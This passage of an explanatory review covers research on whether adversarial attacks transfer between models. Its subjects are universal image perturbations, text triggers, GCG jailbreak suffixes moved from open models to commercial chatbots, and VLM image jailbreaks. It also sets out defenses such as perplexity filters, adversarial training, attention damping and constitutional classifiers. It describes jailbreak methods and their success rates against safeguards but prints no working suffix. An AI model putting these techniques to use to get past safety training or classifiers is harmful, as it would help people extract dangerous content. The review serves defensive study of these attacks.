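The VGG-19 perturbation changed at least 53% of the labels on every network. The GoogLeNet perturbation changed only 39–46% on the other five, a little over half its rate on GoogLeNet itself. Transfer worked best between similar networks. VGG-16 and VGG-19 have nearly the same design, and each one's perturbation changed about 73% of the other's labels. Transfer was similarly high between VGG-F and CaffeNet, which both have eight layers. Transfer could also be stronger in one direction than the other. The VGG-16 perturbation changed 56.5% of GoogLeNet's labels, but the GoogLeNet perturbation changed only 39.2% of VGG-16's.

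Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they call these perturbations "doubly universal" in the paper's introduction. They add "to some extent" when they present the results, which fits the table better.

Transfer is easier in this experiment because any change of label counts as a success, even if two networks switch to different labels, and because all six networks learned the same 1,000 labels from the same photographs. The table has no control for random patterns of the same size, but somewhat smaller random vectors changed only 10% of CaffeNet's labels, so even the lowest rates probably reflect real transfer.

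### Text triggers and shared shortcuts

The 2019 triggers transferred almost perfectly on one task and unevenly on another. For the inference task (SNLI), Wallace and colleagues searched for trigger words using the averaged gradients of two models, then tested the words on a third. This was a version of Decomposable Attention that used ELMo, a method that gives a word a different vector in each sentence. Putting "nobody" in front of the hypothesis cut the third model's accuracy on entailment examples from 90.9% to 0.5%. The five best words lowered its accuracy by 90 points on average, slightly more than for either model used in the search.

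Such complete transfer suggests that the cause is the training data. All three models learned from SNLI, in which "nobody" is the word most strongly associated with contradiction. An attacker can exploit that association without knowing how a particular model works inside.

Question answering gave weaker results. The table shows how often the triggers found on BiDAF made each of four models select exactly the answer the attacker chose.

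| Question type | BiDAF (used in the search) | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF reading characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 31.6% | 14.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% |
| Who | 48.3% | 21.9% | 4.2% | 15.4% |
| When | 44.0% | 20.8% | 31.4% | 18.0% |
| Where | 46.7% | 9.4% | 5.9% | 9.4% |

The trigger for "why" questions did better on the ELMo model than on BiDAF, the model used to find it, while the one for "who" questions almost stopped working on the ELMo model. Part of each trigger was fitted to BiDAF alone. When Wallace and colleagues searched on two copies of BiDAF trained from different random starting points, the new "where" trigger worked on the ELMo model 30.7% of the time instead of 5.9%. Its success on the original BiDAF fell slightly, from 46.7% to 42.9%. The new "when" trigger, however, did worse on the ELMo model than the old one.

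Deleting words from the triggers showed the same overfitting. Every deletion weakened the attack on BiDAF, but some strengthened it on the ELMo model, where a shortened "why" trigger succeeded 72.9% of the time. The researchers chose which words to delete by querying the ELMo model, so this figure does not measure pure transfer.

A trigger found on the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 also worked on the 345-million-parameter version. Explicitly racist statements appeared in 58% of the larger model's samples, compared with 63% of the smaller model's. This is an easy test of transfer because the two models belong to the same family. Zou and colleagues cite a harder test that used ARCA, the search method that later failed on Vicuna. In that study, about half of a set of three-token prompts that drew toxic text from GPT-2 also worked on davinci-002, a later OpenAI model.

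### From Vicuna to commercial chatbots

Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes that transfer by summing the loss over several models as well as several requests. The models' gradients can be added directly when the models split text into the same tokens, because each gradient then has one entry per token in the same vocabulary. Soft prompt gradients can't be matched up this way because each model has its own embedding space.

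Zou et al. (2023) ran GCG on 25 requests and two Vicuna models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and repeated the run with a different random seed. A third run added two models from the Guanaco family, which also derives from LLaMA. They then tested the resulting suffixes on five commercial models, using 388 other requests.

| What the researchers sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
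|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request and an instruction to begin by agreeing | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| At least one of these suffixes works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

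One suffix made GPT-3.5 comply with nearly half of the requests, although it was created without using GPT-3.5's gradients. At least one of several suffixes worked on 86.6% of the requests. The same attacks almost never worked on Claude 2, where the two rates were 1.8% and 2.1%. The paper's overview gives slightly different success rates for the OpenAI models, 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4.

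The columns are not fully comparable. For PaLM-2, the researchers drew eight replies per prompt and counted the attack as a success if any reply complied. For the OpenAI and Claude models, they drew one reply per prompt, with settings that remove randomness.

Joining the three suffixes nearly doubled the success rate on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, which more often failed to interpret the long string and replied with a request for clarification. A suffix can therefore fail on a new model for reasons other than safety training. The wording of the request also mattered, since nearly all the requests that still failed on GPT-3.5 succeeded after a researcher spent up to 30 seconds rewording each one.

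Running the search for longer did not always help. In the run on four models, the loss fell steeply during the first half of the 500 steps and then levelled off, while transfer to the commercial models rose during the first half and then declined. Zou and colleagues read this as a sign that the suffix was overfitting to the four open models in the later steps. Their procedure selects the suffix with the lowest loss, which is then not the one that transfers best.

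### Was it because Vicuna copied ChatGPT?

Vicuna is a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on users' conversations with ChatGPT. Zou and colleagues suggest that this is why their suffixes worked so well on GPT-3.5. Training one model on another's outputs is a form of distillation, and researchers had already found that attacks on image models transfer better between distilled models than between independent ones. If Zou and colleagues are right, a suffix found on Vicuna works on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna acquired some of GPT-3.5's weaknesses in training.

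If this explanation is right, suffixes found on a model trained on Claude's outputs should work better on Claude. Zou and colleagues proposed this test and ran a version of it, searching for suffixes on LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs. These suffixes had a higher average success rate on a group of commercial models than suffixes from the other source models. But that average doesn't show whether they worked better on Claude in particular.

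Other results fit the distillation explanation less well. PaLM-2 is not Vicuna's teacher, yet the better Vicuna suffix succeeded on about a third of the requests sent to it, helped by the eight tries per request. Adding Guanaco to the search raised the rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%, which distillation from ChatGPT doesn't explain. Zou and colleagues suspect that some transfer would occur between any language models trained on similar text.

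Claude 2's low attack success rates may be due to the model's own robustness, a content filter, or both. The chat version appeared to filter the user's message before the model saw it, and it often returned no reply.

### Thirteen open models

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested whether the results hold more widely. They call GCG suffixes "triggers", and by "universal" they mainly mean that a suffix transfers to other models. They repeated the search on the three combinations of source models that Zou and colleagues had used, made three suffixes with each, and tried them on 13 open chat models.

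They changed the measurement in several ways. They drew requests from a reduced set of 50, to avoid AdvBench's near-duplicates, and searched for suffixes using 25 of them. They judged success with the safety classifier Llama Guard instead of a list of refusal phrases. They also subtracted the success rate of the plain request, so that a suffix's score didn't include requests the model would have answered anyway. The transfer tests used the same 25 requests as the search, which should have made success easier.

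The suffixes transferred inconsistently. Those from two of the three combinations had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat, and those from Vicuna alone had some effect on Guanaco-7B. OpenChat-3.5 mostly resisted them. Transfer was weakest to the Llama-2, Gemma and Starling models, which their developers had trained for safety with preference optimization, a family of methods that includes reinforcement learning from human feedback. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and one of the two Starling models, the average gain from adding a suffix was zero.

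Meade and colleagues made suffixes on six preference-optimized models separately and on three pairs, and none of the nine sources produced suffixes that transferred consistently to other models. Suffixes did not transfer in either direction even between the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2.

Part of this failure occurred because the suffixes worked poorly even on the models they were made for. Suffixes made for Llama-2-13B raised the success rate on that model by an average of only 4 points. Two of the three suffixes that the researchers made using both Llama-2 models together drew no harmful answer from either. Each search ran for at most 24 hours, and some had not converged by then. A suffix that fails on its source model is not evidence about whether working suffixes transfer, and a stronger search might have produced some that do.

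The tests of other kinds of safety training are more informative, because several of the models started from the same Llama-2 base model as Llama-2-7B-Chat. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned this base model on examples of good answers, including refusals, without preference optimization. When asked plainly, three of the resulting models gave harmful answers to only 0.2% to 4.8% of requests, averaged across five benchmarks, but GCG broke all three within its first few steps. Suffixes found on other models also generally transferred to fine-tuned models more often than to preference-optimized ones.

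Suffixes made for fine-tuned models also worked well on new requests, including requests for hate speech, which the search had not covered. This is better evidence of universality than tests on AdvBench alone. It also shows that universality does not guarantee transfer, since a suffix could work on new topics and still fail on a similar model.

One of the fine-tuned models bears on the distillation explanation. Meade and colleagues trained it on answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat, its teacher, as Vicuna's developers had used ChatGPT's. The model learned to refuse but did not acquire its teacher's resistance to suffixes. The researchers also tried suffixes from 21 sources, including this model, on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and even those from the best source barely transferred. Distillation may help an attack transfer to the teacher when the teacher shares the weakness, as GPT-3.5 apparently did, but it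 cannot create a weakness in the teacher.

### Why the two studies are compatible

Meade and colleagues do not think their results contradict the earlier ones. When they used the original requests and refusal phrases, they got similar success rates on the open models they checked. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. The GPT-4 difference is hard to interpret because Zou and colleagues had told OpenAI about the attack before publishing, and the company may have changed its models since.

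Zou and colleagues showed that a suffix found on open models can work on models from other developers, and they highlighted the best suffix or the success of any of several. Meade and colleagues instead asked what to expect from a typical run. They call the search reliable only if most runs give a good suffix, and they call transfer consistent only if a suffix works on most other models. A method can fail both tests and still occasionally produce a suffix that works on GPT-3.5. Meade and colleagues explicitly do not rule out such suffixes for preference-optimized models.

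The stricter judge also explains some of the gap, although the researchers did not check whether the harmful replies were relevant to the request.

The type of safety training cannot be the whole explanation either, because GPT-3.5 also went through preference optimization and the suffixes worked on it. One plausible reason is that GPT-3.5 resembles Vicuna. Another is that OpenAI's early version of preference optimization may have been easier to overcome than the one Meta used for Llama-2.

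### What predicts whether a suffix transfers

A statistical study supports the idea that the target's resistance matters at least as much as the source. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, made 10,000 suffixes for each of four chat models and tested them on requests they had not been made for. The strongest predictor of success overall was how far a suffix pushed the model's internal state away from its refusal direction, except on Vicuna, where success depended more on how strongly the request itself activated that direction. Whether the original and new requests had similar meanings made little difference.

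Most of this evidence concerns new requests to the same model, but Ball and colleagues also tested suffixes from each of two models on the other. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, the harder of the two to attack, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama. When suffixes were transferred from Llama to Qwen, much the same factors predicted success as within Qwen. From Qwen to Llama, successes were too rare for any factor to have a statistically significant effect.

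This fits the account in which requests lie at different distances from a refusal boundary. A suffix that overcomes a resistant model is more than strong enough for a weaker one, but a suffix that barely works on the weaker model fails on the resistant one. The zero gains on Llama-2 and Gemma also fit this account. But the cross-model evidence comes from one pair of small models, so the pattern may not hold in general.

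### Jailbreak images that do not transfer

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 40 open vision-language models (VLMs) and found that image jailbreaks rarely transferred between them. Images had seemed likely to transfer better than text, because universal perturbations had transferred between image classifiers and Carlini and colleagues had found it easy to jailbreak VLMs through images.

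In these models, a small network called the connector or projector converts the vision encoder's output into a form the language model can process. The experiments used many combinations of the same encoders and language models, so the researchers could vary one part at a time.

They adjusted an image by gradient descent until the attacked model was likely to give harmful answers to many different requests. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus then graded how harmful and helpful the replies were. Every image succeeded within 500 steps on the model it was made for, whether or not the language model had gone through safety training. Each image was universal in that it drew harmful answers on many subjects, including to requests held out from the search.

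None of the images made for a single VLM worked on another, even one with the same vision encoder or language model. Schaeffer and colleagues then made one image for each of three different sets of eight VLMs. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its set in about as many optimization steps as it took to jailbreak one, but it did not work on any model outside the set.

They found partial transfer only when the models were nearly identical:

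| Target | What happened with the image made for the original model |
|---|---|
| Same starting point, extra training data | The harmfulness score rose from about 15% to 40–60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model |
| Same model after three passes through its training data instead of one | The score was about 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack |
| Same starting parts, trained in two stages instead of one | No transfer |

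The two-stage model differs from the original in how its developers trained the connector. They first trained only the connector, keeping the language model fixed, and then trained both together, so the second stage began with a different connector. This change was enough to stop the attack, which suggests that the way a VLM feeds pictures into its language model determines whether an image transfers.

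Schaeffer and colleagues did get strong transfer when they made one image to attack eight close relatives of the target at once. It worked nearly as well on the target as an image made for that model, except when the target was the two-stage model. Few attackers have eight near-copies of a commercial VLM, and the researchers do not define precisely how similar the models must be. They also stress that they failed to find transferable images but did not prove that none exist.

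Their tentative explanation is that an image gives the search too much freedom. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values with 256 levels each, or about 6.3 million bits, while a 20-token suffix has a few hundred. The search can therefore find a pattern that exploits details of eight models at once, and nothing forces it towards weaknesses that all VLMs share. This explains why eight models were as easy to break as one. But ordinary image perturbations also have hundreds of thousands of bits, and they transferred between classifiers in 2016, so freedom alone can't be why these images fail to transfer.

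### Shared inputs and private representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offered another explanation for this contrast. A data-space attack alters the input, which all models receive in the same form, while a representation-space attack alters the vectors that one model computes from it. They argue that data-space attacks can transfer because models trained on similar data give similar answers to similar inputs. The models' internal vectors can still be arranged quite differently, in which case a change to one model's vectors doesn't carry over to another's.

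The paper proves this for a simple case. Suppose a network turns an input $x$ into a list of $H$ numbers, $\phi(x)$, and computes its output by multiplying them by weights $w$ and adding the results:

$$f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x).$$

A second network uses the same numbers after a rotation $Q$, with weights rotated to match:

$$\tilde\phi(x)=Q^{-1}\phi(x),\qquad \tilde w=Q^{\mathsf T}w.$$

The rotations cancel in the output, since $\tilde w\cdot\tilde\phi(x)=w\cdot QQ^{-1}\phi(x)=f(x)$. The two networks produce the same output for every input, including altered ones, so any data-space attack works equally well on both.

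Now the attacker adds a vector $\delta$ to the internal numbers instead. The first network's output changes by $w\cdot\delta$, and the second's changes by $\tilde w\cdot\delta=w\cdot(Q\delta)$. If the attacker can use any $\delta$ up to a fixed length, the most damaging choice against the first network points along $w$. The effect on the second network, as a fraction of the effect on the first, is then

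$$R=\frac{w\cdot(Qw)}{\|w\|_2^2}=\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and its rotated version.

For example, let $\phi(x)=(1,3)$ and $w=(2,1)$, so that the output is 5. If $Q$ is a quarter-turn anticlockwise, the second network has $\tilde\phi(x)=(3,-1)$ and $\tilde w=(1,-2)$, and its output is also 5. Adding $\delta=(2,1)$ to the first network's numbers gives $(3,4)$ and an output of 10. Adding the same vector to the second network's numbers gives $(5,0)$ and an output of 5, so the attack has no effect on the second network.

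If the rotation is random, $R$ behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. It is negative half the time, in which case the attack pushes the second network the wrong way, and its average is zero. Its typical size, ignoring the sign, is

$$\mathbb{E}\,|R|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}.$$

This is about 0.035 for vectors of 512 numbers and 0.012 for vectors of 4,096, the size of Vicuna-7B's embeddings. At 4,096, by the paper's bound, the chance that the attack keeps even a tenth of its strength, in either direction, is below three in a billion. A longer $\delta$ would not help, because the direction would still be wrong half the time.

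The proof shows that two models can give the same output on every input even though representation-space attacks don't transfer between them. As Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that real models are related in this way. Separately trained networks differ by more than a rotation and don't give identical outputs, so data-space attacks transfer imperfectly between them.

### Testing the distinction

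Gupta and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack in four settings, of which the proof is the simplest. In the second, they trained ten copies of an image classifier on small photographs with ten labels, varying only the random starting points. They then looked for a single change that made one copy give 20 images of one class another chosen label. Changes to the pixels worked about as often on the other copies as on the attacked one, or slightly less often. Changes to the activations at an inner layer worked much less often on the other copies. Of these, changes to the first layer transferred best, perhaps because the copies had not yet diverged much there.

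Allowing larger changes strengthened the attacks on the source model but did not improve transfer. Attacking up to seven copies together did not clearly improve transfer either, although joint attacks did help in the experiments on question answering and on closely related VLMs.

For language models, Gupta and colleagues tested transfer with soft prompts, which alter a model's embeddings directly and so count as representation-space attacks. They optimized 80 vectors at the start of the prompt to draw harmful answers from one model, then gave the same vectors to other models with embeddings of the same length. The vectors almost never worked on the other models. This evidence is limited, however, because the optimization was unstable and how well the vectors worked on the source model varied a lot between random seeds.

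Soft prompts did transfer between 13 versions of one Llama model that researchers had fine-tuned for different lengths of time and on different data. The versions' internal vectors for the same text pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models. Jailbreak images similarly transferred between near-identical VLMs.

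Gupta and colleagues also measured similarity with CKA, which compares how two models arrange a set of texts relative to each other and ignores rotations. Some pairs of independent models scored as high as 0.99. Such pairs resemble the two networks in the proof, with much the same arrangement in different coordinates. The paper also discusses the hypothesis that models' representations converge as the models grow. Convergence in arrangement alone would not be enough for a soft prompt to transfer from one model to another.

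In the fourth setting, the researchers used GCG to find a text suffix on two VLMs at a time, then tested it on 14 others from the suite that had resisted image transfer. A single suffix's success rate on the new models ranged from 0% to 100%, and tended to be higher on those built on the same language model. Text suffixes can therefore transfer between VLMs even when jailbreak images don't, though they often fail to.

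Gupta and colleagues argue that the image attacks failed to transfer because, for the language model, an image works like a change to its internal vectors. This is the weakest part of their account, because every VLM receives the same pixels, so an altered image is literally a change to shared input. Their evidence is that the vectors leaving the connector were dissimilar in every pair of VLMs they compared. When they skipped the connector and optimized those vectors directly against the language model, the attack transferred to other VLMs. The connector, where the models differ, is also the stage that stopped transfer to the two-stage VLM.

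It may be more accurate to say that an attack transfers when both models process the altered input in the same way. Separately trained language models process much text in the same way because they learned from similar data, and ImageNet classifiers do so with photographs. VLMs that use different connectors for image input apparently don't process arbitrary pixel patterns in the same way. The experiments cover only VLMs with such connectors, and the similarity measures are rough and may not predict whether an attack transfers between a given pair of models.

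### Images that do transfer?

If images fail to transfer because the search exploits details specific to the attacked model, restricting the search should help. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) report that it does in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*. Their attack, UltraBreak, uses one open VLM to make a single image intended to work on new requests and new models. They tested it on six open VLMs from several developers and on small commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They report that its average success rate on models not used in the search was clearly higher than that of earlier gradient-based attacks.

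Beating those attacks is a modest achievement, since they hardly transferred at all. But transfer from a single source model would be notable, because Schaeffer and colleagues did not achieve it with sets of eight. It would also support their suspicion that the search for an adversarial image has too much freedom, because UltraBreak limits the search by favouring smooth patterns that keep working when moved, turned or resized.

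The result also narrows the claim about representations. According to Cui and colleagues, the restrictions steer the search towards recognisable structures such as letters and shapes. Any useful VLM has to recognise these, whatever connector it uses, so an attack built from them relies on an ability the models share.

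## Can the weakness be trained away?

If one pattern makes a classifier fail on most images, the developers can add that pattern to the training images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried this in 2016 on VGG-F, the network their perturbations had fooled most often.

### The experiment on VGG-F

Researchers computed ten universal perturbations for VGG-F, then trained the network for five more passes over the data. In each pass, every image had an even chance of staying clean or receiving one of the ten patterns, picked at random. They scaled each added pattern to the smallest size that changed the network's label for that image, because the network overfitted more when they added the patterns without scaling them.

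After this training, they computed a new perturbation for the altered network, again with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 10. It fooled the network on 76.2% of validation images, down from 93.7%. The error rate on clean images rose slightly. They then repeated the procedure with ten new perturbations and five more passes, and the next perturbation fooled the network on 80.0% of images. Further rounds did not bring the rate below 76.2%. The rise to 80.0% may mean little, since the algorithm finds a different perturbation each time the order of the images changes.

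Readers concluded from this that training on universal attacks helps only a little. The network learns to withstand the patterns it has seen, but a new search finds others that fool it.

The experiment was small, however, with one network and ten patterns that stayed the same throughout each round. Shafahi and colleagues later let the perturbation change during training:

$$\min_w\ \max_{\|v\|_p\le\xi}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell(w,\,x_i+v).$$

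The attacker adjusts $v$ to raise the average loss while the developer adjusts the weights $w$ to lower it, so the network never has a fixed set of patterns to memorise. This took about twice as much computation as ordinary training. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* found that adversarial training protects better against universal perturbations than against changes made for a single image, but lowers accuracy on clean images. Training can therefore do more for image classifiers than the 2016 result suggests.

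### What Zou and colleagues expected

In 2023, Zou and colleagues used ten years of research on images to consider what would happen with language models. Developers of image classifiers had tried adding a separate detector for adversarial inputs, but these detectors "universally failed". An attacker can look for an input that fools both the detector and the classifier, which Zou and colleagues considered as easy as fooling the classifier alone.

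Zou and colleagues were doubtful about robust training. Developers of image classifiers almost never use the best methods, because these take too much computation, lower accuracy on ordinary images, and usually protect only against a narrowly defined attack. They left open how the "arms race" between attacks and defenses would go for language models, but thought the history of computer vision was a reason to consider alternatives to repairing a model that can already generate harmful content.

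The researchers offered these as lessons from vision, not as firm predictions, and noted some contrary evidence. In their tests, the newer commercial models had resisted suffixes better than the older ones. The researchers asked whether more of the usual safety training might already solve part of the problem.

### Filters for improbable text

Because most GCG suffixes are gibberish, a language model assigns them a very low probability. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is for a given model:

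$$\mathrm{PPL}(x_{1:n})=\exp\Big(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_{1:i-1})\Big).$$

A message has a perplexity of 10 if every token has a probability of 0.1, and 10,000 if every token has a probability of 1 in 10,000. A message with 20 tokens of each kind has a perplexity of about 316, so a filter that blocks everything above 100 would stop it but let through a plain request with only the first kind.

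*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* tested such a filter soon after GCG appeared. The filter stopped the GCG suffixes of the time but also blocked some harmless requests. The researchers then searched for suffixes that would both jailbreak the model and pass the filter, and mostly failed.

This went against earlier findings on image models. An attacker who can adjust 150,528 pixel values loses little by having to satisfy a second condition, but it is a serious obstacle for someone attacking a language model with 20 tokens and a gradient that only roughly predicts the effect of each swap.

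But the filter relies on the suffixes having high perplexity, which is a side effect of the search method. Jailbreaks that people write by hand are ordinary sentences, and so are the readable suffixes that Yeo and colleagues used to suppress refusal. Both have ordinary perplexity, so the filter cannot separate them from harmless requests.

### Training on suffixes

HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark for comparing jailbreak attacks, came with a training method called R2D2. It maintains a pool of suffixes and keeps updating them with GCG while the model learns to refuse, so the suffixes adapt as the weights change. In this respect it resembles Shafahi and colleagues' method more than the 2016 experiment.

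The resulting model resisted GCG much better than models with ordinary safety training, but it lost some quality in ordinary conversation. It was also considerably weaker against plain-language jailbreaks written by another language model. Both results match what Zou and colleagues reported from vision, where robust training reduces a model's ability and protects against only a narrow class of attacks.

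Researchers have since found more efficient ways to do adversarial training. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* says that recent work has improved methods for scaling it up, but that attackers still routinely find new ways to elicit harmful behavior from new models. It also cites developers' own reports that prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model processes, succeeds about half the time when attackers get ten tries. If the tries were independent, each would succeed only about 7% of the time, so a defense that looks good against one attempt can be poor against repeated ones.

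### Damping the suffix inside the model

Developers can also try to block the mechanism that suffixes use. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that strong GCG suffixes dominate the attention at the last template tokens before the reply, and used this to build a defense that needs no training.

Of all the contributions that the user's message makes to the template tokens through attention, their method takes the 1% with the highest attention scores and shrinks each to a tenth of its size. This does not require detecting a suffix or locating its tokens.

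In the earlier dominance score example, the request contributed $(1,0)$ and the suffix $(1,2)$, which gave the suffix a score of 0.75. If the method shrinks the suffix's contribution to $(0.1,0.2)$, the total becomes $(1.1,0.2)$ and the suffix's score falls to $(0.1\cdot1.1+0.2\cdot0.2)/1.25$, or 0.12.

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the defense on 1,500 prompts with GCG suffixes, about 60% of which had worked on each model without the defense. They also tested the models' ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and AlpacaEval, which rates answers to ordinary instructions.

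| Model | Attack success, before and after | AlpacaEval, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% → 9.3% | 65.6% → 63.4% | 56.7% → 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% → 16.3% | 35.2% → 34.2% | 57.5% → 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% → 23.7% | 54.3% → 52.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% |

The defense cut the success rate by more than half on every model and lowered ability by at most about two points. That is a much better tradeoff than robust training achieved in vision.

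The test was easier than the one in 2016, however, because Ben-Tov and colleagues used suffixes that GCG had found on the undefended models, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran a new search against the retrained network. A search that took the damping into account might find suffixes that spread their influence over many small contributions. The defense is probably also less effective against handwritten jailbreaks, which work without dominating the attention as much.

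### "Universal jailbreak" as laboratories use the term

Most of the defenses that companies use in their products target a broader class of attacks than suffixes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, defines a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach, possibly automated, that reliably gets past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of questions in one domain and obtains highly detailed, specific and harmful information. The paper focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

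They chose this definition because a person without expertise would need help with many separate steps to make such a weapon and could not check the answers. An attack would therefore be of little use to that person unless it worked on nearly every question and gave detailed, correct answers.

AI labs use "universal jailbreak" to mean a strategy, such as a template with a slot for the question, a way of rewording each question, or a conversation over several turns. The exact text can change from one question to the next, whereas a jailbreak suffix is one fixed string.

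AdvBench also has a wider range of questions. It covers many subjects, while laboratories typically set eight or ten questions in a single domain to see whether one strategy gets answers to all of them. A suffix with an 84% success rate, like the one for Llama-2, would have only a 17% chance of getting through all ten if its success on each question were independent. The questions resemble each other, so the chance is probably higher.

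The laboratory test is easier for attackers in one respect, because they know the questions in advance and can adjust their strategy until it works on all of them. A strategy that succeeds on ten known questions may be fitted to those ten, so its success is weaker evidence of generalization than a suffix's success on unseen requests.

Other organisations use similar definitions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, defines a universal jailbreak as an attack that works across a range of malicious requests to a given model. Neither definition requires the attack to transfer to other models.

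### Classifiers around the model

Sharma and colleagues propose a defense that leaves the chat model unchanged and adds two other models. An input classifier checks the user's message, and an output classifier checks the reply as the chat model writes it.

The developers begin with a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language about what to allow and what to block. For example, the rules allow explaining high-school chemistry but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers for each category. The developers translate and paraphrase these, combine them with known jailbreak techniques, and train the classifiers on the results and a large pool of harmless text.

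At every token of the reply, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the reply. Sharma and colleagues list GCG among the attacks that this method mitigates. It probably works because the suffix changes what the chat model does, while the classifier evaluates the resulting answer, and a harmful answer is recognisable whatever string produced it.

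They tested an early version with a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. They invited 405 people, set ten forbidden questions and offered up to \$15,000 for a universal jailbreak. A separate language model graded the answers against a checklist of points that a useful answer would contain.

The participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task, with a central estimate of 4,720. None submitted a strategy that got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. No strategy got more than six answers with detail similar to the unguarded model's. One submission seemed to succeed, but it benefited from a software fault that kept sending text for up to 128 tokens after the classifier raised an alarm.

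The early version also refused far more harmless requests than the later ones, which made it unsuitable for everyday use. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, aimed at chemical weapons, and tested it on automated jailbreak attempts it had not been trained on. It blocked over 95%, compared with 14% for the chat model alone. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the system by 23.7%.

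These drawbacks are smaller than those of robust training in vision. The chat model's weights do not change, so it loses no ability on the questions it is allowed to answer. The main drawbacks are that the classifiers block some harmless requests by mistake and require extra computation.

### Breaking and rebuilding the classifiers

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that further testing at Anthropic found jailbreaks that got past the first classifiers. Some of these jailbreaks also made the chat model less capable, so attackers who used them often got worse answers. Claude Opus 4 normally answers 74.2% of the difficult science questions in GPQA Diamond correctly, but it scored 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the loss varies, and that other attacks may well reduce performance less.

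The new design replaces the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the reply together with the message that prompted it. In the comparison, red teamers (testers who attack the system) tried to get answers to eight CBRN questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a high-risk vulnerability when one attack got the model to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

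| System | Attackers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 9 |

The drop between the first two rows could easily be luck, since 226,000 queries at the original rate would have turned up about four vulnerabilities instead of two. The third system had the same rate as the second over many more queries, which makes the improvement more credible, although Cunningham and colleagues had changed the questions and the payments by then.

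Attackers needed 27 hours on average to find each of the four attacks that got the original system to answer all eight questions. Against the exchange classifier, attackers found only one such attack, after 100 hours.

The exchange classifier alone took about 50% more computation than the original pair. The system in the third row runs a small classifier on every conversation and passes about 10% of them to a larger one. The small classifier can raise many false alarms without much harm, because an alarm only leads to a second check. Together with other improvements, this two-stage design cut computation by a factor of 5.4.

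To save more, the team used the chat model's own activations. A linear probe multiplies the activation vector $\psi_t$ at token $t$ by learned weights $W$, adds a constant, and turns the result into a probability with the sigmoid function $\sigma$:

$$p_t=\sigma(W^{\mathsf T}\psi_t+b).$$

The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. A single odd token could trigger it, so the team averages the raw scores over a window of tokens during training. If four tokens in a row score −3, −3, 5 and −3, the third alone gives a probability of 99%, while the average of −1 gives 27%.

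The probe, like the refusal direction, is a direction in the model's activations. If a jailbreak suppresses refusal but leaves the model's representation of harm intact, a probe could still detect the harm. Cunningham and colleagues find that probes and separate classifiers catch partly different cases and work best together.

The final system flagged 0.05% of conversations in real traffic and used one-fortieth of the computation of the exchange classifier. By the earlier figures, that adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run the chat model. In 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a strategy that got the system to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's.

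The company that built the system reported these results, and the bounties did not cover everything attackers can do. Expert testers outside the programme used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that finds universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers and a classifier from OpenAI. Over 3,700 hours of human attacks on Constitutional Classifiers had produced only one full success.

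Attackers have broken the best detectors, as expected. But these classifiers made the attacker's task much harder, whereas Zou and colleagues had described it as equally easy with a detector in place.

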